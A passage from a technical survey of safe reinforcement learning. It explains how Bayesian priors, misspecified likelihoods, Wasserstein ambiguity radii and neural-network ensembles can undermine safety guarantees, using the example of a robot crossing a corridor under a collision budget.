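This difference shrinks as $1/n$, while the posterior standard deviation shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$, so the prior's effect eventually becomes small compared with the remaining uncertainty. In a corridor where $p$ is barely above 0.05, the optimistic prior leads to deployment in 11.8% of logs with 100 crossings and about 6% of logs with 10,000.

In this argument, $n$ counts the samples of a single state-action pair. Lobo and colleagues assume that every pair appears infinitely often as the log grows, and Wang and Zhou assume that the number of visits to each pair the policy uses grows in proportion to the log's length. Logs from cautious operators satisfy neither condition for dangerous actions, and the posterior for an untried action is the same as its prior.

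The normal approximation can also be poor when the probability is near zero, because it needs many occurrences of the event, not just many trials. With $p = 0.001$, about 90% of logs with 100 crossings contain no collision. For those logs, a uniform prior gives a posterior that is highest at zero and decreases from there, unlike a normal curve.

A large number of states makes both problems worse. An environment with 50 states and 5 actions has 12,250 free transition probabilities, but the theorem as stated keeps the number of parameters fixed while the data grow. *Bernstein - von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) lets that number grow too, and finds that credible sets built from the posterior covariance then need a stronger condition, that an approximation error stays small even when multiplied by the number of parameters.

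### A flat prior is not neutral

The flat Dirichlet prior, with every $\alpha_i = 1$, is a strong assumption when there are many possible next states, though Petrik and Russell call it "uninformative", as do Wang and Zhou.

Suppose an action has 100 possible next states, and 50 logged transitions led to only 5 of them. With $\alpha = 1$, the 95 unseen states together receive

$$\frac{95 \times 1}{50 + 100} \approx 63\%$$

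of the posterior mean. With $\alpha = 0.01$ they receive $0.95/51$, or about 2%. If 10 of the unseen states are collisions, the flat prior alone gives an average collision probability of 6.7%. That is over a budget of 0.05, although the log does not contain a single collision.

The flat prior is so pessimistic here because almost all vectors of 100 probabilities spread the probability over many states. Before any data, it gives a probability below $10^{-80}$ that some five states together receive 90% of the transitions, as they do for a robot that moves one cell at a time in a grid. The prior also depends on how finely the designer divides the environment. If the designer splits each state into ten and the 50 transitions still lead to only 5 states, the unseen states' share rises from 63% to 95%.

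A small $\alpha$ fixes this but creates false confidence about rare events. In the corridor example, with $\alpha = 0.01$ for both outcomes, the 95% upper bound on $p$ after 100 crossings without a collision is 0.00003, compared with 0.029 under the uniform prior. If the true collision probability is 0.01, then 37% of logs contain no collision, and for those logs the bound is too low by a factor of about 300. The bound's coverage is therefore 63%. No single value of $\alpha$ gives both cautious estimates of collision risk and realistic estimates of where a robot can go. Separate values for different next states can do both, if the user knows which states an action could plausibly reach.

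### A truth that the prior excludes

A poor prior loses its influence as data accumulate, as long as it gives some density to models near the true one. If it excludes those models, more data cannot correct it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that the posterior then concentrates near the models in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

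Suppose an engineer is certain that $p$ is at most 0.04 and uses a uniform prior from 0 to 0.04. If the true value is 0.06, the posterior concentrates near 0.04 as the log grows. The posterior probability that the corridor is within budget is always 1, whatever the log contains.

The engineer can still detect the mistake from the data. A collision probability of 0.04 predicts about 40 collisions in 1,000 crossings, with a standard deviation of 6, so a log with 60 should make the engineer doubt the prior. But they have to make this comparison separately, because the posterior only gives the relative probabilities of the models that the prior allows.

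Such exclusions often come from a simplifying assumption. Petrik and Russell treated next states that were missing from the data as impossible in order to shrink their Hoeffding sets, and a prior built the same way would exclude every kind of collision not yet in the log. A prior on functions can also exclude the truth by ruling out the true function's shape. In *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (2018), credible sets that behave well for step functions have asymptotically zero coverage when the true function is piecewise linear. Repairing them requires enlarging the sets by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, since a constant factor is not enough.

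### A likelihood that leaves something out

The Dirichlet update treats all transitions from a state-action pair as independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption can fail if the state omits a variable that affects the transitions. Suppose the corridor is crowded one day in five, but the robot's state does not record whether it is crowded. Each crossing has a collision probability of 0.255 on crowded days and zero on other days, so the average is 0.051. The log covers ten days with ten crossings each.

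Collisions now come in clusters, so a run of quiet days can make the corridor look safe. With the uniform prior, the rule deploys in 18% of logs instead of 3.4%. When the average is barely above 0.05, the error rate stays near 17% however long the log is, because the posterior narrows faster than the evidence justifies.

The posterior in this example has the right centre and the wrong width. In their 2012 paper, Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that this happens in general. Let $V$ be the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter, with its sign reversed so that it is positive, and let $D$ be the variance of the log-likelihood's slope there. The posterior covariance is approximately $V^{-1}/n$, whereas the estimate itself varies over repeated datasets with covariance

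$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1} D\, V^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. It equals the posterior covariance when the likelihood is correct, because then $D = V$. In the crowded corridor, the sandwich variance per crossing is 0.142, compared with 0.048 under the posterior, so the posterior's standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.7.

In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, an analyst assumes normal data with variance 1 when the true variance is $\sigma^2$. A 95% credible interval for the mean then has 67% coverage if $\sigma = 2$ and over 99.9% if $\sigma = 0.5$. Coverage approaches 0 as $\sigma$ grows and 1 as $\sigma$ shrinks.

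Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, recommends replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance. In large samples, this generally lowers the long-run expected loss. The estimate of that covariance can be poor in small samples, so Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, build the sandwich formula into a likelihood, combine it with a prior and average over the unknown variance. In their small simulation study, this improved calibration when the prior information was accurate.

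Correcting the posterior's width helps only if the posterior is centred on the right value. Suppose a human operator collected the log and, when the corridor was crowded, made only one in ten of the crossings that the robot would make. Only 2.4% of the logged crossings then take place in a crowded corridor, so the posterior converges to a collision probability of 0.006. The robot can't see the crowd and crosses regardless, so its collision probability is 0.051. Given a long log, almost every operator would deploy the robot, with or without the sandwich correction.

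The figure of 0.006 is a pseudo-true value, the parameter that fits the data best within a wrong model. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian should base decisions on such a value. In the class of linear models they study, the posterior for the real quantity of interest concentrates at the pseudo-true value only under priors that treat the misspecification as negligible, and the result fails under small changes to those priors. They offer wider intervals that cover the true parameter on average over every prior in their class. The width depends on how badly the model fits the data at its best-fitting parameter. If the model has to match only one collision rate, it fits the operator's log perfectly, so this measure of misfit adds no width.

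### How far a poor prior can move the guarantee

When the likelihood is correct, a simple bound limits the error that a wrong prior can cause. Let $\pi$ be the user's prior and $\pi_0$ the correct prior for the environment, and let $w(P) = \pi_0(P)/\pi(P)$ be the ratio of their densities. Suppose that, for every model $P$, $w(P)$ lies between some number $m$ and $rm$.

Let $B$ be the set of models in which the policy exceeds its budget, and let $q \le \delta$ be its posterior probability under $\pi$. Both analyses multiply their prior by the same likelihood, so changing the prior only reweights the posterior by $w$:

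$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_0}(B \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{\int_B w\, d\pi(P\mid\mathcal{D})}{\int_B w\, d\pi(P\mid\mathcal{D}) + \int_{B^c} w\, d\pi(P\mid\mathcal{D})} \;\le\; \frac{rm\,q}{rm\,q + m(1-q)} \;\le\; \frac{r\delta}{1-\delta+r\delta}.$$

In the worst case, $w$ equals $rm$ on all unsafe models and $m$ on all safe ones, so the odds of a violation rise by at most a factor of $r$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $r = 3$, the violation probability is at most 13.6%. To keep it at 5%, the user must require a posterior violation probability of at most 1.7%. In the corridor with a uniform prior, the user can then deploy only after a log with no collisions.

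The constant $r$ is the largest density ratio divided by the smallest. If the user trusts each density only to within a factor of three in either direction, $r$ is 9 and the bound is 32%. The values of $r$ multiply across independent priors. If 50 state-action pairs matter and each has a prior with $r = 1.1$, the combined $r$ is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ and the bound is 86%, which is too weak to be useful.

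The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The ratio of the uniform density to the Beta(1,49) density is unbounded, because the Beta(1,49) density falls to zero at $p = 1$. But a log with 2 collisions in 100 crossings makes values of $p$ near 1 practically impossible. Switching from Beta(1,49) to the uniform prior raises the posterior probability of a violation from 1.9% to 11.4%, which multiplies the odds by only 6.7.

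Even when $r$ is small, the guarantee is still an average, now over models drawn from $\pi_0$. It does not extend to a single fixed model, because $\pi_0$ would then put all its probability on one point and no finite $r$ would exist. The derivation also fails if the prior excludes the true model, or if the likelihood is wrong, since the reweighting assumes that both analyses use the same correct likelihood.

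### Trying other priors

The most direct remedy is to repeat the calculation under several priors. This takes little extra computation, because the user can keep the sampled models and weight each by the ratio of the new prior density to the old one, as long as the weights do not vary too much.

In the corridor, it is more useful to find which priors would change the decision. After two collisions, the rule deploys under a Beta$(1,b)$ prior only if $b$ is at least 24, which is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and adding at least 23 imaginary safe crossings. The operator can then judge whether experience in similar corridors amounts to that much evidence. If reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the log is too short to settle whether to deploy.

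Another option is a matching prior, which the user selects because its credible bounds have nearly the right frequentist coverage. For a single smooth parameter, the Jeffreys prior has this property, and the coverage error of its one-sided bounds typically shrinks at a rate of $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. In the corridor, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(½,½), and like the uniform prior it allows deployment after at most one collision. In an MDP, the relevant quantity is the expected cost $C_P(\pi)$, which depends on all the transition probabilities along the policy's path. A prior that matches for one policy's cost need not match for another's, so a planner that compares thousands of policies has no single matching prior.

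### Recalibrating the posterior

Neither repair helps with a wrong likelihood. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, instead adjust the posterior's spread until its regions reach the intended coverage. They raise the likelihood to a power $\omega$, which for a Dirichlet posterior means replacing each count $n_i$ by $\omega n_i$. An $\omega$ below 1 widens the posterior, as if the log were shorter. The algorithm chooses $\omega$ as follows:

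1. Create, say, 200 new datasets by drawing observations from the log with replacement.
2. Compute the $1-\alpha$ credible region for each of them with the current $\omega$.
3. Count how often these regions contain the estimate from the original log. This share, $\hat c$, stands in for the unknown coverage.
4. If $\hat c$ is close enough to $1-\alpha$, stop. Otherwise add a multiple of $\hat c - (1-\alpha)$ to $\omega$ and return to step 2.

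If an analyst assumes a variance of $\sigma^2$ for normal data and the true variance is $\psi^2$, the correct value is $\omega = \sigma^2/\psi^2$. By the same reasoning, $\omega$ should be about 0.34 in the crowded corridor, so 100 crossings count as 34. Even if the log contains no collisions, the posterior probability that the corridor is over budget is then 17%, and the operator has to collect more data. To find this value of $\omega$, though, the algorithm must resample whole days, because resampling single crossings breaks up the clusters and gives an $\omega$ near 1. Someone therefore has to suspect the clustering before the algorithm can correct for it.

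The method has a more serious weakness when events are rare. If the log contains no collision, neither does any resampled dataset. The estimate from the log is then zero, and since every region runs from zero up to some bound, they all contain it and $\hat c$ equals 1. The algorithm treats the regions as too wide and keeps raising $\omega$, which pushes the upper bound on $p$ towards zero. This is the wrong direction for a safety constraint, so the user has to cap $\omega$ at 1 or avoid the method when the log contains few violations.

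Syring and Martin require that the posterior concentrate on the correct value, so recalibration cannot fix a posterior fitted to the log of the operator who avoided crowds. They also note that a single scale cannot correct a posterior with the wrong shape, and that the calibrated posterior will generally be too wide in some direction. If crowding affects only one corridor, the same $\omega$ would also discount the data from every other room.

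The method recalculates the posterior for every resampled dataset and every trial value of $\omega$. With 100 data points and 2,000 posterior draws, this took Syring and Martin less than five seconds. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) warns that fast convergence depends critically on the starting value and the step size. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) speeds up the method by giving the observations continuous random weights instead of resampling them.

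### Checking coverage on simulated logs

An operator can also measure the error rate directly by fixing a true model, simulating many logs from it, running the whole procedure on each log, including the policy search, and counting how often the deployed policy exceeds its budget. With 1,000 logs, the standard error of a 5% rate is 0.7 percentage points. The table of deployment rates reports the same kind of check, using exact probabilities instead of simulation. The most informative models in that table are those just above the budget, because an unsafe corridor is hardest to recognise there.

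The errors a coverage check can find depend on which models are taken as true. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) describes how to estimate by simulation the coverage of credible sets from an approximate posterior. If the simulated parameters are drawn from the prior, this test detects errors in the approximation but not in the prior, because an exact posterior passes under any prior. Testing the prior requires fixed models that were not drawn from it. With thousands of transition probabilities, nobody can test every possible model, so a good result applies only to the models tested.

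Simulating from a model fitted to the log has a similar limit. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) compares two ways of calibrating confidence sets for a related method. Resampling the data tends to be conservative, while simulating from a fitted parametric model can give narrower sets whose coverage is too low if that model is wrong. In the crowded corridor, simulating independent crossings would give an error rate of 3.4% for the uniform prior, and including crowded days in the simulation would give 18%.

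## What does a distributionally robust guarantee promise when the radius is wrong?

For a Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an estimate $\hat P$, the worst-case guarantee carries over to the real environment if $W(\hat P, P^*) \le \epsilon$ for every state and action. The user can't check this inequality directly because the true dynamics $P^*$ are unknown, and so must justify the radius indirectly.

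### Two gaps to cover

Let $P_{\log}$ be the transition model of the environment that produced the data. By the triangle inequality,

$$W(\hat P, P^*) \;\le\; W(\hat P, P_{\log}) + W(P_{\log}, P^*).$$

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the log grows. The second is the difference between the data source and the deployment environment, caused, for example, by a worn wheel or a simulator with the wrong friction, and a longer log does not reduce it. A radius that covers only sampling error tends to zero with more data, so any real difference eventually exceeds it.

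Statistical theory supplies radii for the first term, while the second requires outside evidence, such as measurements on several robots. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) lists guarantees for a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows. Such a radius suits a lasting difference, but the user still has to know how large that difference could be.

### Radii from measure concentration

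Fournier and Guillin bounded the probability that a sample lies far from the distribution that produced it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use their result to choose a radius. For $n$ independent observations of a vector with $m \ne 2$ coordinates, and $\epsilon \le 1$,

$$\Pr\big(W(\hat P_n, P_{\log}) \ge \epsilon\big) \;\le\; c_1 \exp\big(-c_2\, n\, \epsilon^{\max(m,2)}\big).$$

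The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $m$ and on how fast the distribution's tails fall off. Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives, for large enough $n$,

$$\epsilon_n = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}.$$

With this radius, the worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true cost with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound holds for all decisions at once, so the optimizer's curse does not invalidate it. It can justify a safety claim if the observations are independent and come from the deployment environment. The distribution's tails must also fall off exponentially, as they always do for bounded quantities such as positions inside a building.

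The exponent $1/m$ makes the radius shrink very slowly in high dimensions. For example, suppose the next state is uniform on a unit cube with $m$ coordinates, and the distance between two states is their largest coordinate difference. Cubes of half-width $r = \tfrac12 (2n)^{-1/m}$ around the $n$ data points fill at most half of the volume. At least half of the probability must therefore move further than $r$ to reach a data point, so the Wasserstein distance between the true and empirical distributions is at least $\tfrac14(2n)^{-1/m}$ for every dataset. With ten coordinates, this lower bound is 0.117 for 1,000 observations and 0.059 for a million. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states that, for the distance used here, halving the radius takes $2^m$ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much for ten coordinates.

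Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the formula too conservative in practice. The constants from the proof give a ball that misses the true distribution with probability far below $\delta$, and the formula does not depend on the observed values.

Dimension does no harm when the uncertain quantity is a single number. Kandel and Moura use the radius

$$\epsilon = D\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}},$$

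where $D$ is the width of the range of possible values. In the corridor, $D = 1$, so 100 crossings give a radius of 0.245 at 95% confidence, and a radius of 0.03 takes about 6,700 crossings. Kandel and Moura apply the formula to the prediction errors for one constraint at a time. It cannot hold for whole next-state vectors in general. In the ten-coordinate example it would give 0.0024 for a million observations, but the true distance is at least 0.059.

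### Smaller radii for fewer cost functions

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out that the cost bound can hold even if the ball misses the true distribution, so a smaller radius can be enough, as with RSVF's sets. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) proves that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, can be enough for a class of loss functions. With high probability, the true expected loss of every function in the class is then at most its worst-case value over the ball plus a residual of order $1/n$.

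This rate can be derived for a single cost function with standard deviation $\sigma$ and steepest slope $L$. Its sample average falls below the true mean by more than $1.64\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ in about 5% of large datasets. If the space is unbounded and the slope $L$ persists far out, the worst-case mean over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ exceeds the sample average by exactly $L\epsilon$. A radius of $1.64\,\sigma/(L\sqrt n)$ is therefore enough to cover the shortfall in about 95% of large datasets, whatever the number of coordinates. Gao extends the rate to classes of functions that are not too rich, under further conditions on the distribution and the functions.

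Gao's result can support a safety claim in reinforcement learning, but the user has to prove that the future costs of every policy the planner might return satisfy the theorem's conditions. The user also has to subtract the residual from the budget.

Another way to avoid the slow rate is to exploit independence. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) builds a separate ball for each independent part of the uncertain vector, so the set shrinks at the rate of the lower-dimensional parts. Estimating ten independent disturbances, one per joint of a robot arm, would then take far less data than estimating a general ten-dimensional vector. A collision that jolts all ten joints together would violate the independence assumption.

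### Radii that tune performance

Some popular rules choose a radius that works well on average without bounding the probability of an unsafe policy. Gao describes Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's approach as choosing the smallest radius at which the ball probably contains a distribution that shares an optimal decision with the true one. This radius is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and yields a confidence region for the optimal decision, but it need not bound the true cost. Suppose two routes have true collision probabilities of 0.06 and 0.2, and the estimates from the log are 0.02 and 0.1. The first route is better under both sets of probabilities, so a radius of zero is enough, even though that route's estimated collision probability is a third of the true one. The theory is also asymptotic, and *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) argues that applications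 need finite-sample bounds.

Cross-validation chooses a radius by solving the problem for many radii on part of the data and keeping the one whose decision has the lowest cost on the rest. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested different radii on portfolios of ten assets, with 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. As the radius grew, the cost on new data first fell and then rose. Near the radius where this cost was lowest, the share of datasets in which the worst-case value bounded the true cost climbed steeply towards 1. They could not explain this pattern theoretically. A radius tuned for performance therefore tends to be one where a slightly smaller radius would be much less reliable, and the user has no control over the resulting failure rate.

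Rare collisions also make the validation score uninformative. If the operator holds out 20 of the 100 crossings and the true collision probability is 0.06, there is a 29% chance that the held-out crossings include no collisions.

The bootstrap comes closer to a coverage guarantee. It draws new datasets from the log with replacement and sets the radius to the distance from the log that 95% of them stay within. For a log with 2 collisions in 100 crossings, the radius is 0.03, so the ball reaches exactly to the budget of 0.05. For a log without collisions, the radius is zero. The bootstrap rule approves the corridor after two or fewer collisions, so if the true probability is just above 0.05, it approves the corridor in 11.8% of logs, not 5%. The optimistic Beta(1,49) prior gives the same error rate.

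Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, predicts the radius and then calibrates the prediction on held-out cases, using split conformal methods. Suppose an operator knows what radius would have been needed in each of 19 earlier corridors. If the new corridor is exchangeable with them, meaning that any of the 20 is equally likely to need the largest radius, the largest of the 19 radii is sufficient with probability at least 95%. The needed radius can be defined as the distance from an early log to later behaviour, so it can cover deployment changes too. However, the 95% is an average over corridors, like the guarantee from a prior. In experiments, Guo found reliable calibration in controlled settings but no general improvement in the size of the radius or the quality of decisions.

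### When the radius is too small

Suppose the true model lies outside the ball, at a distance of at most $\epsilon + \eta$ from the centre for every state and action. Mix it with the centre:

$$Q = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\eta}\,P^* + \frac{\eta}{\epsilon+\eta}\,\hat P.$$

Turning $\hat P$ into $Q$ takes a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\eta)$ of the transport that turns $\hat P$ into $P^*$. So $W(\hat P, Q) \le \epsilon$, which puts $Q$ inside the ball, and $W(Q, P^*) \le \eta$.

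Let $u$ be the worst-case future cost of a deterministic policy $\pi$, as computed by the robust Bellman update, and let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant, the most that $u$ changes per unit of distance. Since $u$ accounts for the worst model in the ball, it accounts for $Q$:

$$u(s) \;\ge\; c(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_y Q(y|s,\pi(s))\,u(y) \;\ge\; c(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_y P^*(y|s,\pi(s))\,u(y) - \gamma L\eta.$$

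The true future cost $u^*$ satisfies the same equation with $P^*$ and no error term. If $\Delta$ is the largest amount by which $u^*$ exceeds $u$ in any state, subtracting gives $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma L\eta$. A policy whose worst-case cost is at most $d$ therefore satisfies

$$C_{P^*}(\pi) \;\le\; d + \frac{\gamma L \eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Guo uses the same mixture to bound how much the worst case over a single step changes with the radius.

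In the corridor, a ball of radius 0.03 around 0.02 certifies that $p \le 0.05$. If the true probability is 0.06, the certificate does not hold, but the true probability exceeds the certified limit by only 0.01. The mixture with weight 3/4 on the truth and 1/4 on the centre gives exactly 0.05. With a single step and a distance of 1 between the outcomes, the bound on the excess is $L\eta = 0.01$, which equals the actual excess.

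Over a long run, the excess grows just as smoothly with $\eta$ but much faster. For example, the robot may slip into a collision, which costs 1 and ends the run. If the estimated slip probability is 0, the radius is 0.001, a collision is one unit away and $\gamma = 0.99$, the certified cost is 0.090. A true slip probability of 0.002 raises the cost to 0.165. The excess of 0.075 is close to the bound of 0.090 and larger than many budgets, although the radius was only 0.001 too small.

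### Why the Lipschitz constant is rarely known

When there are only a few states, the planner can compute $L$ directly from the values of $u$. If a neural network represents $u$, comparing sampled pairs of states can miss where $u$ is steepest, and multiplying the slopes of successive layers often gives a bound that is far too large. The network may also differ from the function the robust update defines.

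A bound derived from the dynamics often fails too. Suppose the one-step cost has slope at most $L_c$, and that under the policy and the estimated model, two nearby states lead to next-state distributions at most $K$ times as far apart as the states themselves. Then $L \le L_c/(1-\gamma K)$, provided that $\gamma K < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives $100\,L_c$ for $K = 1$ and no bound for $K = 1.02$. For a walking robot close to falling, $K$ easily exceeds 1.02, because a tiny difference in posture decides whether the robot stays upright.

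Collision costs usually jump from 0 to 1 at contact, so no finite $L$ exists. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the true distribution puts all its probability on the point 0, and the cost is 0 there and 1 at every positive number. The worst-case cost is 1 for every positive radius, even though the ball is centred on the true distribution. The effect is smaller for a robot that always passes a wall with some clearance. With 2 cm of clearance, a ball of radius 0.1 cm lets the adversary put 5% of the probability on a collision, and with 0.5 cm of clearance it allows 20%.

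A looser bound does not require $L$. The difference between $P^*$ and $Q$ is $\eta/(\epsilon+\eta)$ times the difference between $P^*$ and $\hat P$, so the one-step excess is at most $\eta/(\epsilon+\eta)$ times the range of $u$. In the corridor, this bound allows an excess of 0.25 instead of 0.01.

### When the radius is too large

Suppose a robot can cross the corridor for a reward of 2 or take a longer route for a reward of 1. The estimated collision probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005, the budget is 0.05, and both estimates have the same radius $\epsilon$. If the robot crosses with probability $w$, its worst-case cost is $0.005 + 0.015\,w + \epsilon$.

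| Radius | Highest allowed $w$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.035 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| 0.040 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 0.045 | 0 | 1 |
| above 0.045 | none | no feasible policy |

The reward falls steadily until the robot always takes the long route, and then even that policy fails.

A problem without a constraint still has a solution when the radius is too large. In the portfolio problem of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the robust solution approaches an equal split between all assets as the radius grows, whatever the data. For some losses, including that of a newsvendor deciding how many papers to stock, the radius adds the same amount to the worst-case loss of every option, so it does not change the decision. Under a fixed budget, adding the same amount to every policy's worst-case cost can put all of them over the limit.

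Long horizons make this likely even at small radii. For example, a robot might stay in its dock, where no collision has ever occurred. If the metric places a collision one unit away, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of 0.05, the worst-case cost of staying there exceeds the budget once the radius is above 0.00053. Kandel and Moura's formula gives a radius that small only after about 21 million observed transitions from the dock. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst-case cost rises with the radius until the adversary can move all the probability to the worst state, after which a larger radius makes no difference.

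When no action seems feasible, Kandel and Moura's algorithm takes the one with the smallest predicted violation. This keeps the system running, but the guarantee no longer applies. An operator might instead reduce the radius until some policy satisfies the robust constraint. The confidence level of the original radius then no longer applies, because the new radius was chosen to make a policy feasible.

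### A wrong centre, metric or set of moments

An error in the centre can do as much harm as an equal error in the radius. Guo proves that, for a single step, the worst-case cost changes by at most $L$ times the sum of the distance between two centres and the difference between their radii. Any centre, including a learned model's output, is acceptable if the radius covers its error. But if the planner represents that model by a finite number of simulated outcomes, the radius must also cover the error from this second round of sampling. Guo warns that ignoring it can lead to systematic undercoverage.

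If the log is biased, more data can lead to an unsafe deployment. The human operator mostly avoided crowds, so the collision probability estimated from the log converges to 0.006, while the robot's true probability is 0.051. With Kandel and Moura's formula and a centre of 0.006, the ball contains the true probability until the log has about 3,000 crossings. After roughly 3,100, the whole ball lies within the budget, and the operator would deploy an unsafe robot.

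The metric determines which errors the radius covers, and Zhu and colleagues list a mis-specified transport cost among the choices that can make a method fail. In the earlier example with the states "clear", "near" and "collision", the estimated cost was 0.01, and with "collision" 5 units from "near", a ball of radius 0.05 certified a cost of 0.019. Suppose a small change in braking moves 0.05 of the probability from "near" to "collision". The true cost is then 0.055. This change has size 0.25 in the chosen metric, so the radius is short by 0.2. The Lipschitz constant is only 0.18 because the metric places "near" and "collision" far apart. The bound on the excess over the certified cost is therefore $0.18 \times 0.2 = 0.036$, which equals the actual excess. If the user had assigned the move an infinite distance, no finite radius would have covered it.

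For moment-based sets, the standard deviation usually matters most. At $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 4.36 estimated standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is $r$ times the estimate and the mean is correct, the one-sided Chebyshev bound on the probability of exceeding the budget becomes

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + 19}.$$

The bound is 10.6% for $r = 1.5$ and 17.4% for $r = 2$. An error in the mean has less effect at this scale. If the estimated mean is half a standard deviation too low and the standard deviation is correct, the bound rises from 5% to 6.3%. When costs are rare, both estimates can be wrong at once. A log without collisions gives an estimated mean and standard deviation of zero, so the margin disappears.

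### Radius errors and prior errors

The table sets these failures beside those of a Bayesian guarantee.

| Error | Consequence for safety | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Prior too optimistic, truth still possible | Odds of a violation rise gradually | Fades |
| Prior excludes the truth | Posterior can be certain and wrong | Remains |
| Radius too small for sampling error | Excess cost grows in proportion to the shortfall | Fades |
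| Radius too small for a deployment change | Excess cost grows in proportion to the shortfall | Remains |
| Radius too large | Reward falls, then no policy is feasible | Fades only if the radius shrinks |
| Log from a biased source | Ball or posterior closes in on the wrong model | Gets worse |
| Metric makes a real change too expensive | Excess cost grows, and an infinite expense removes all cover | Remains |
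| Moments underestimated | Violation probability rises gradually | Fades, slowly for rare costs |

When the radius is too small, the mixing bound limits how far the cost can exceed the budget, but not the probability that it does. The density-ratio bound for a wrong prior limits only the probability of a violation. An operator who can tolerate a cost slightly over budget may therefore find a radius error more acceptable than a wrong prior, provided that $L$ is small. If any excess is unacceptable, the mixing bound doesn't help, because the guarantee fails once the true dynamics lie outside the ball and the policy has used its whole budget.

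The distance argument can also bound the harm from a prior that excludes the truth. If the policy meets its budget in some model within $\eta$ of the real one, its true cost is at most $d + \gamma L\eta/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is now the constant for that model's cost function. For the engineer who ruled out collision probabilities above 0.04 when the true value was 0.06, the nearest allowed model was 0.02 from the real one, and the true cost exceeded the budget by 0.01.

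## Can an ensemble of neural networks stand in for a posterior?

A Dirichlet posterior suits an environment with a manageable number of discrete states. When the state is a camera image or the angles of many joints, engineers usually train a neural network to predict the next state, and the exact posterior over its weights is intractable. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks trained on the same logged data, with their disagreement used as a measure of model uncertainty. A policy has one expected cost under each network, and several methods treat these costs like draws from a posterior.

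### Building an ensemble and using its disagreement

Each network in the ensemble, called a member, takes a state and an action and predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the next state $s'$. Training usually minimises

$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

on average over the logged transitions. A larger $\sigma$ softens the penalty for a wrong mean but raises the second term, so $\sigma$ settles near the typical size of the error. Members differ because they start from different random weights, and often because each learns from its own resample of the log. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, train five small networks in this way on transitions from a simulated walking robot.

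The predicted $\sigma$ describes randomness in the transitions, whereas the spread of the members' means describes model uncertainty. For $K$ members, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the spread by

$$u(s,a) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \big\|\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big\|^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means.

Many methods simulate a run by picking a random ensemble member at each step, which *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls trajectory sampling. Because this redraws the model at every step, it would underestimate the average cost for the robot in the rubble, as the mean model does. Keeping one member for the whole run avoids this error.

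Suppose five ensemble members predict expected costs of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08 for a policy, and the budget is 0.05. The mean of 0.04 meets the budget, but the policy is rejected under a rule that uses the worst member's prediction or one that uses the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations, which is 0.078. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to single transitions. Its ambiguity set contains every model whose predictions lie within a multiple of the spread around the mean prediction, and its guarantee assumes the multiple is large enough for the set to include the true model.

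Other methods subtract a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from the reward. This discourages the policy from entering uncertain regions but doesn't limit its cost, because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps simulated runs within regions where the ensemble's uncertainty is below a threshold, which it sets with a heuristic.

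### LAMBDA and the log-barrier method

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, introduced LAMBDA, which learns from camera images. It does not train several networks. It fits a normal distribution to the weights that a single network passes through during training, and draws sets of weights from that distribution, which takes less memory than an ensemble. The algorithm works as follows:

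1. Run the current policy for an episode and store the images, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Pick 32 stored sequences of 50 steps and update the network on them.
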